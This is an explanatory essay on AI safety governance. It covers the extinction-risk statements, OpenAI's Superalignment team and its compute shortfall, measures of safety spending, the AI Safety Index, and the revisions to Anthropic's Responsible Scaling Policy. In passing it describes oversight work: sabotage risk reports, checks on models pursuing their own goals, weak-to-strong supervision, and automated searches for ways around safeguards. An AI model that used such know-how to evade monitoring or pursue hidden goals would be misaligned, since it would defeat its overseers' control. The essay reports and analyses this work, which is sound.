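Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that many more people inside the industry could accept. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman, Hassabis, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it. Amodei also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the text is short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

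The brevity worked, but it left the statement without a threshold, a deadline or a request to any lab, so the head of a company could sign it and still approve a larger training run. Some commentators suspected public relations, or an attempt to encourage rules that would burden smaller competitors. Even so, after May 2023 it was hard to dismiss the risk of extinction as something only outsiders believed in, because the people building the technology had signed the statement.

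The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. By 26 July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the pause letter received. Of these, 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

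| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Demand | Stop training larger models | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Applies to | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No particular system | AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Ends | After six months or more | No end point | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
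| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The new demand corrects one of the pause letter's main weaknesses because it ends when people have solved the problem, not on a set date. Russell, who signed both, told the institute that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The prohibition is conditional, as he says, but it is permanent if scientists never agree. Nobody has specified how many must agree or who would count them.

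The prohibition is also weaker than the pause in one respect. The pause would have applied to the next large training run, whereas the prohibition lets labs keep improving their models until they reach superintelligence. A regulator would have to recognise that point in advance, and the institute's descriptions of it vary. The statement's website refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a threshold a lab could cross years earlier.

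*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the results of an American poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because it counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race. The clear majority of 64 percent is a better measure of support for the statement.

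The coalition had also grown well beyond the technology world. Signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, along with evangelical leaders, actors, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. In 2023 the institute had relied mostly on scientists and technology executives, and its critics had complained that these groups should not decide the matter for everyone else.

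By November 2026 the Future of Life Institute had moved its attention to an earlier stage of development. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opposes work that labs could pursue for some time before anyone agreed they had reached superintelligence.

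## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the share of effort spent on safety

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after Sam Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, but broke the team up less than a year later. Critics often cite the episode as evidence that frontier labs neglect safety. It also raises the questions of how much of the industry's work goes into safety and whether a small share is necessarily too small.

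### The pledge and the plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It gave itself the same four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and would count them as solved only if its evidence convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team.

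Developers usually align chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. This method works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a program too complex for its reviewers to follow, they may reward code that merely looks right. OpenAI therefore expected its existing methods to fail for superintelligence.

OpenAI planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the work. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) stresses that this first AI researcher had to be trustworthy. OpenAI planned to achieve this in three steps.

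1. Train the system on tasks that people struggle to judge, with other AI systems helping them to evaluate its work. The team would also study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Deliberately train misaligned models and see whether these checks catch them.

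In the team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, a weak model supervised a stronger one, as people would one day have to supervise a machine smarter than themselves. The researchers used this setup because no superhuman model existed. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With an adjustment that let GPT-4 rely on its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It outperformed its supervisor but still fell well short of its full ability.

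### Did the team get its computing power?

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. OODA Loop quotes Leike as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, until they "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

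For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received close to the promised 20 percent. It got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Most said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff forced Altman's return, but one said the problem had been there from the start. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

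Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because former employees could lose their equity under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Although anonymous testimony is normally weaker than a signed statement, these accounts agree with what Leike said publicly, so the evidence that the team was short of compute is strong.

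OpenAI's promise was so vague that it is hard to say whether the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company toward the total.

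The phrase "secured to date" matters even more, because it fixes the pledge at 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI hypothetically had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its supply every year after that, the pledge would still be 20 units in the second year, when the supply would be 300.

| Year | Total compute | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if the team gets 5 units a year |
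|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even under the generous interpretation, OpenAI could have kept its promise in the fourth year by giving the team less than 1 percent of its compute. If the promise allowed most of the compute to come at the end, the 1 to 2 percent The New Yorker reported would have been on schedule. OpenAI closed the team before the first year was over, so nobody could find out whether the team would have received the rest.

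### OpenAI's reply and what replaced the team

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment on the 20 percent. It told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about making much stronger ones safe.

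No single team took over the old team's work. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic that August. Leike had already gone there to lead similar work. Spreading safety staff across a company lets them influence products that a separate team might only criticize. But they no longer have their own budget, so it is harder to notice if their share of the company's resources shrinks.

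OpenAI still wanted to automate research after the team ended. In 2023 it wanted an AI researcher specifically for alignment, but its current plan for 2028 is for AI systems to do a significant part of its research in general. Such systems could work on alignment or on other research, so how much they help safety will depend on the work OpenAI gives them. According to Tech Brew's summary, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

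### Papers, people and money

Counting papers is one way to estimate the field's effort. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used a classifier to identify safety research from the titles and abstracts of scientific articles. It found about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022, or about 2 percent of all AI research. The number roughly quadrupled over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew fast.

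This figure is several years old, and it gives a minor paper on image recognition the same weight as a major one on deceptive models. Companies also keep much of their research secret. If they publish safety work more readily than the methods behind their best models, safety's share of the effort is smaller than its share of the papers.

AI safety is a small field. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, a writer who tracks its growth, listed AI safety organisations and estimated the full-time staff at each. He counted about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in governance and other non-technical work, compared with about 400 in total in 2022. His list covers organisations with an explicit safety focus, so it misses many academics and engineers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. Even five times his total, about 5,500 people, would be fewer than many individual technology companies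 employ.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is also small. McAleese's earlier survey of grant records put AI safety spending by Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder at the time, at about $46 million in 2023. Alibaba's plan for computing infrastructure averages nearly $18 billion a year, almost 400 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because grants exclude what the labs spend on their own safety teams, and researchers are cheaper than data centres. It may also soon be out of date. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience" together, and 1 percent of that would be more than five times Open Philanthropy's 2023 total.

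### Anthropic's snapshot

None of these counts includes computing power, which the Superalignment team was short of. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It chose this measure partly because, in its words, compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

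From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In the part of that work led by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic considers both figures conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not measure the whole effort.

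Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent are shares of different totals. Anthropic's figure is a share of the research compute it was using in 2026, while OpenAI's was a share of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI's supply grew at anything like the rate in the table, 6 percent of a frontier lab's research compute in 2026 is far more than OpenAI had pledged for that year.

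The snapshot covers one week, and Anthropic chose the categories and did the sorting itself. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that outsiders would need the category definitions and the chance to rerun the classification on a random sample. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

### Does human feedback count as safety?

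The definition of safety work can change its measured share of effort more than a real change in spending would. A hypothetical lab might use 100 units of compute for research and development, with 74 going to pretraining and other capabilities work, 20 to training from human feedback, and 6 to research that is only about safety, such as interpretability and tests for deception. Its safety share is 6 percent if only the last category counts, and 26 percent if training from human feedback counts too.

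| Treatment of human-feedback training | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Safety | 26 / 100 | 26% |
| Half of each | 16 / 100 | 16% |
| Left out altogether | 6 / 80 | 7.5% |

Both the lab's advertised figure of 26 percent and a critic's figure of 6 percent could be accurate. Suppose the lab then moves 5 units from interpretability to human feedback to make its chatbot more pleasant. The narrow measure falls from 6 percent to 1 percent, but the broad measure stays at 26 percent. If the lab had promised to keep the broad share above 25 percent, it could abandon most of its dedicated safety research and still keep that promise.

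The narrow definition of safety work, which excludes training from human feedback, is better for measuring work that would not otherwise get done. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for this training anyway, and OpenAI itself did not expect it to work on superintelligence. The broad definition is still defensible, because the training makes models refuse many harmful requests. It was also one of three pillars of OpenAI's alignment research before 2023, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The narrow definition undercounts safety, but a company cannot raise the figure simply by improving its products.

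People who want to slow AI down need a legal definition of capabilities research, because a limit on it is useless if labs can relabel the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI escape the limit. The simplest rule would count everything a lab does, but they prefer exemptions, partly so that labs can use the compute freed by the limit for safety. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if it proved too hard to police.

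Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log each computing job and publish the totals. In their example disclosures, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. Auditors could then easily confirm a fall from 66 to 20 percent. But if the margin is 6 percent of all compute, it might be as large as the share a typical lab uses for safety, and auditors could not distinguish a lab that used 6 percent of its compute for safety from one that used almost none.

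### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers much more than spending. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks such as losing control of AI. On the grading scale, 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and the 2026 scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

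| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The top three developers' scores barely changed in a year when their models improved greatly. This only weakly supports the concern that safety is falling behind, because the index does not measure safety on a scale comparable with capabilities. Small changes in score may also reflect different indicators or reviewers.

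Companies get their lowest marks for existential safety. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in December 2025. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reported that the best grade was a C− by July 2026. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

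The grades are based on policies, testing and openness, so a company that does good work in secret scores badly. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which is a reason to read its press releases with care, though a panel of experts assigns the grades. The index is most useful for comparing companies, and it can't show that a C+ is enough or that a company would reach an A by spending more.

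### Is a small share too small?

A small share of total effort can be enough, as brakes are a small part of a car's cost but can still stop it. Whether 2 or 6 percent is enough for AI safety depends on how hard the problem is and how much each extra unit of effort achieves, and the share alone doesn't measure either.

Extra compute probably has diminishing returns. Under the rule for safety learning in Gan's model, a lab that raised its safety share from 6 to 20 percent would learn only about 40 percent faster, which is a substantial gain but not enough to close a wide gap. More money would also have limited effect in the short run, because it takes years to train people who can supervise good alignment research, and funding can't guarantee new insights.

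Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates how much more compute for safety would help. The model lets a lab take the compute from its customers instead of from capabilities research, and give safety more of it early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, this cuts it to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. When *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

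*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The extra compute roughly halves the hazard *H* in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, but they illustrate how a lab could be spending far too little on safety and still face an unacceptable risk after spending more.

Gan also finds little downside to promising safety research a fixed share before anyone knows how well it works, which supports a pledge like OpenAI's. This doesn't hold when safety work also advances capabilities, so a pledge would work best if it defined safety work narrowly. OpenAI's pledge didn't define it.

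Anthropic has long argued that some safety research needs capable models. If so, part of what looks like capabilities spending is an investment in safety. The Superalignment plan depended on capable models, since its first goal was to build an AI as good as a human researcher. This need is a good reason to build a strong model and study it, but a poor reason to start training the next one before the study is finished. Without some limit, the same argument would justify any amount of capabilities work.

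It also encourages labs to leave safety until late, when models are most informative but the least time remains. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) interprets Anthropic's approach as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead over competitors to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Anthropic might have longer if its rivals also agreed to slow down, but a lab that counts on this makes its most important research depend on other companies' decisions.

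AI may now do enough safety work to make old headcounts misleading. For example, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met its goal for an automated system that searches for ways around its safeguards, a job it had previously shared with hundreds of outside testers. According to 박정환, about 30,000 agents were working at once on a single Anthropic platform in August 2026. If even a few percent of them do competent safety research, they could outnumber the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count, though agents are still much less reliable at problems where nobody can check the answer.

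As agents take over more research, the way a lab divides its compute also becomes the way it divides its labour. The 12 percent in Anthropic's snapshot is therefore more encouraging than the 6 percent, because it means safety has a larger share of the fastest-growing kind of research. But most of the other 88 percent probably goes to making the next model more capable.

The better evidence that safety research gets too few resources comes from particular projects. The Superalignment team asked for chips to run experiments, and OpenAI routinely refused, even though the team's allocation was far below the promised share. A few refusals would prove nothing, since every research group wants more compute, but OpenAI routinely turned down a team working on a problem it had called a possible cause of human extinction. An outside evaluator could learn more from a list of the safety experiments a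 lab turned down, and the reasons, than from the percentage it spent on safety.

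## Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing stronger models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. OpenAI's compute pledge had set aside computing power for safety research but included no plan for what would happen if the research came too late. The open letter published six months before Anthropic's policy had asked for an immediate pause, whereas Anthropic would pause only if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the general promise, and that November it said it had met the policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

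### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It sorted models by capability into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and assigned safeguards to each level. It aimed to prevent catastrophes causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
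|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful (Claude 2, in 2023) | Basic security, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security that should stop non-state attackers; release only if expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
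| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Containment measures mainly protect a model from theft, and Anthropic had to put them in place before training the model. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model, and had to be in place before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. Training could therefore continue while the company was still working on the deployment measures.

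The procedure for training went as follows.

1. Anthropic tests its models for warning signs of the next level every time their effective compute grows fourfold, and also every three months.
2. If a test finds warning signs and the next level's containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and carries on.
3. If the measures are not ready, it stops training and investigates.
4. If the test turns out to have been too cautious, Anthropic writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes.
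5. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until the measures are in place.
6. If the model has already passed that level, Anthropic locks away its weights and considers deleting them.

Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It therefore counts better algorithms as well as more chips, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed limit on computation.

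Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but its next test would come after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, still short of 600. This margin works only if Anthropic can estimate where the danger begins. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

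Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document it wrote for the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Under the 2023 text, Anthropic might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. But ordinary competition did not justify loosening the rules. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so.

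### Two thresholds in practice

The policy worked best on the risk from biological and chemical weapons. By 2025, Anthropic's models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. That May it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers for both users' requests and the model's answers. The company never had to pause, and Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build these safeguards, at a cost it calls reasonable.

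This record has two blemishes. In the same month, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. It argued, plausibly, that terrorists were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one, but it loosened the standard just as the standard was about to apply. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, also notes that the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, which shows that a company can believe in good faith that its safeguards are active when they are not.

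From March 2025 the policy included a threshold for automating AI research, called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level. It conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. The report was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that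 did not include AI R&D-4.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the research-automation section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February. It agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated anything, which had become the main question by the autumn.

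### What became of the promise to stop

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next version, in February 2026, dropped this language.

| Version | Date | Main changes that bear on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
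| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but allows weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones; doubles the longest gap between tests to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the general promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
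| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still choose to pause; lets the Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for AI-accelerated progress |

The exception for rivals in version 2.0 was in a footnote, and few people seem to have noticed it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct people who believed this.

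The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep the ASL-3 protections, but most of the harder requirements are now recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. In an appendix, it still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research.

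- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

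If Anthropic and two rivals were all close to building such a model, and only one rival could show that it had strong safeguards, neither promise would apply. The first requires Anthropic to be clearly ahead, and the second requires every competitor to show strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" stopping anyway, but it has not promised to. As with the Charter's promise to assist a rival, the commitment would not apply in a close race like this one, when it would be most useful.

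Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause and replaced part of it with a commitment to match careful competitors. In the game between two labs, this is the strategy of slowing down if the other lab does. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which will be hard to get while labs keep their best models secret.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

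Anthropic's main reason is competition. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic had never faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company also mentioned the lack of effective regulation.

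Anthropic gave two further reasons in the announcement. First, thresholds that looked clear on paper had proved ambiguous, and by the time a long laboratory study of a model's abilities was finished, stronger models were available. Second, some of the safeguards were beyond what any single company could achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

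The old policy also created a bad incentive, as Williams and Freund explain. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means paying for very expensive safeguards, or even stopping, a company has a reason to decide that the model falls just short. Removing the penalty should make Anthropic more candid about danger, but it also means that less happens when the company admits a danger exists.

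The two reviewers at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or openly drop the promise, and they thought the last option was best. They still had several objections. A real pause would have hurt the company, which would have made it a credible warning to governments. A report that finds the risk too high would have much less effect if the company goes ahead anyway. Other labs might also copy the weaker promise without the new transparency. And if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign for it harder than it was. They also thought Anthropic could have made easy promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

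Others were angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI labs worthless.

Anthropic broke no rules when it changed the policy in 2026. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and its board approved the change by the agreed procedure. But in 2023 it had told readers to expect mostly incremental amendments, such as a new safety level or a better test, and had specifically rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own. The 2026 policy is based on a version of that argument. People who relied on the original promise, for instance when deciding whether to work at Anthropic, therefore have a fair complaint.

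### The threshold Anthropic said it met

Version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds with a single, more demanding one, which Anthropic has since revised twice. A company now reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and progress is likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

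Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so doubling the rate would require it to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, since twice as many experiments rarely produce twice as much progress.

Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down by the same amount, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic wanted the rule to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had been hard to define. The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date to which Anthropic's August Risk Report applies. The timing is awkward, though the exclusion would not cover a company whose progress was visibly accelerating.

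In the public version of that report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2", just below the threshold. METR, whose staff also read a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

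The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so "less than 2" was accurate but falsely reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Anthropic therefore shared an important doubt with its reviewer but left it out of the public summary.

The company's position then changed quickly in the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might fail to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, in its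 documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that that model did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the 10 November statement, which concerned the company's direction rather than a single model.

Acting on expected acceleration is sensible because, as Zinner notes, much of the evidence arrives late. The research behind a model is finished before anyone can measure the result, so a company that waited for proof would take precautions one model generation too late. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, and Zinner reports that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

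Some readers thought the announcement was late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Under Anthropic's policy, the company plans to do the following:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
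- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer

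Several of these were under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and recorded the fourth goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The threshold therefore changed little about the company's immediate work. The industry recommendations at the same threshold are much tougher. They call for a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse the models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

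### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also links capabilities to safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. For AI research, Critical includes progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. It thus kept an explicit commitment to stop, but the pace that triggers it is much faster than the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

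The same framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the damage from any one adjustment. But if several labs had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of its weakest rival, and repeated small reductions could add up to a large one.

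Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. When a model approaches one, the company plans its response and sets protections against theft and misuse. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. All three companies' rules now take competitors' actions into account, although the companies differ in how much they would still do alone.

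### What can a company achieve with a rule it can change?

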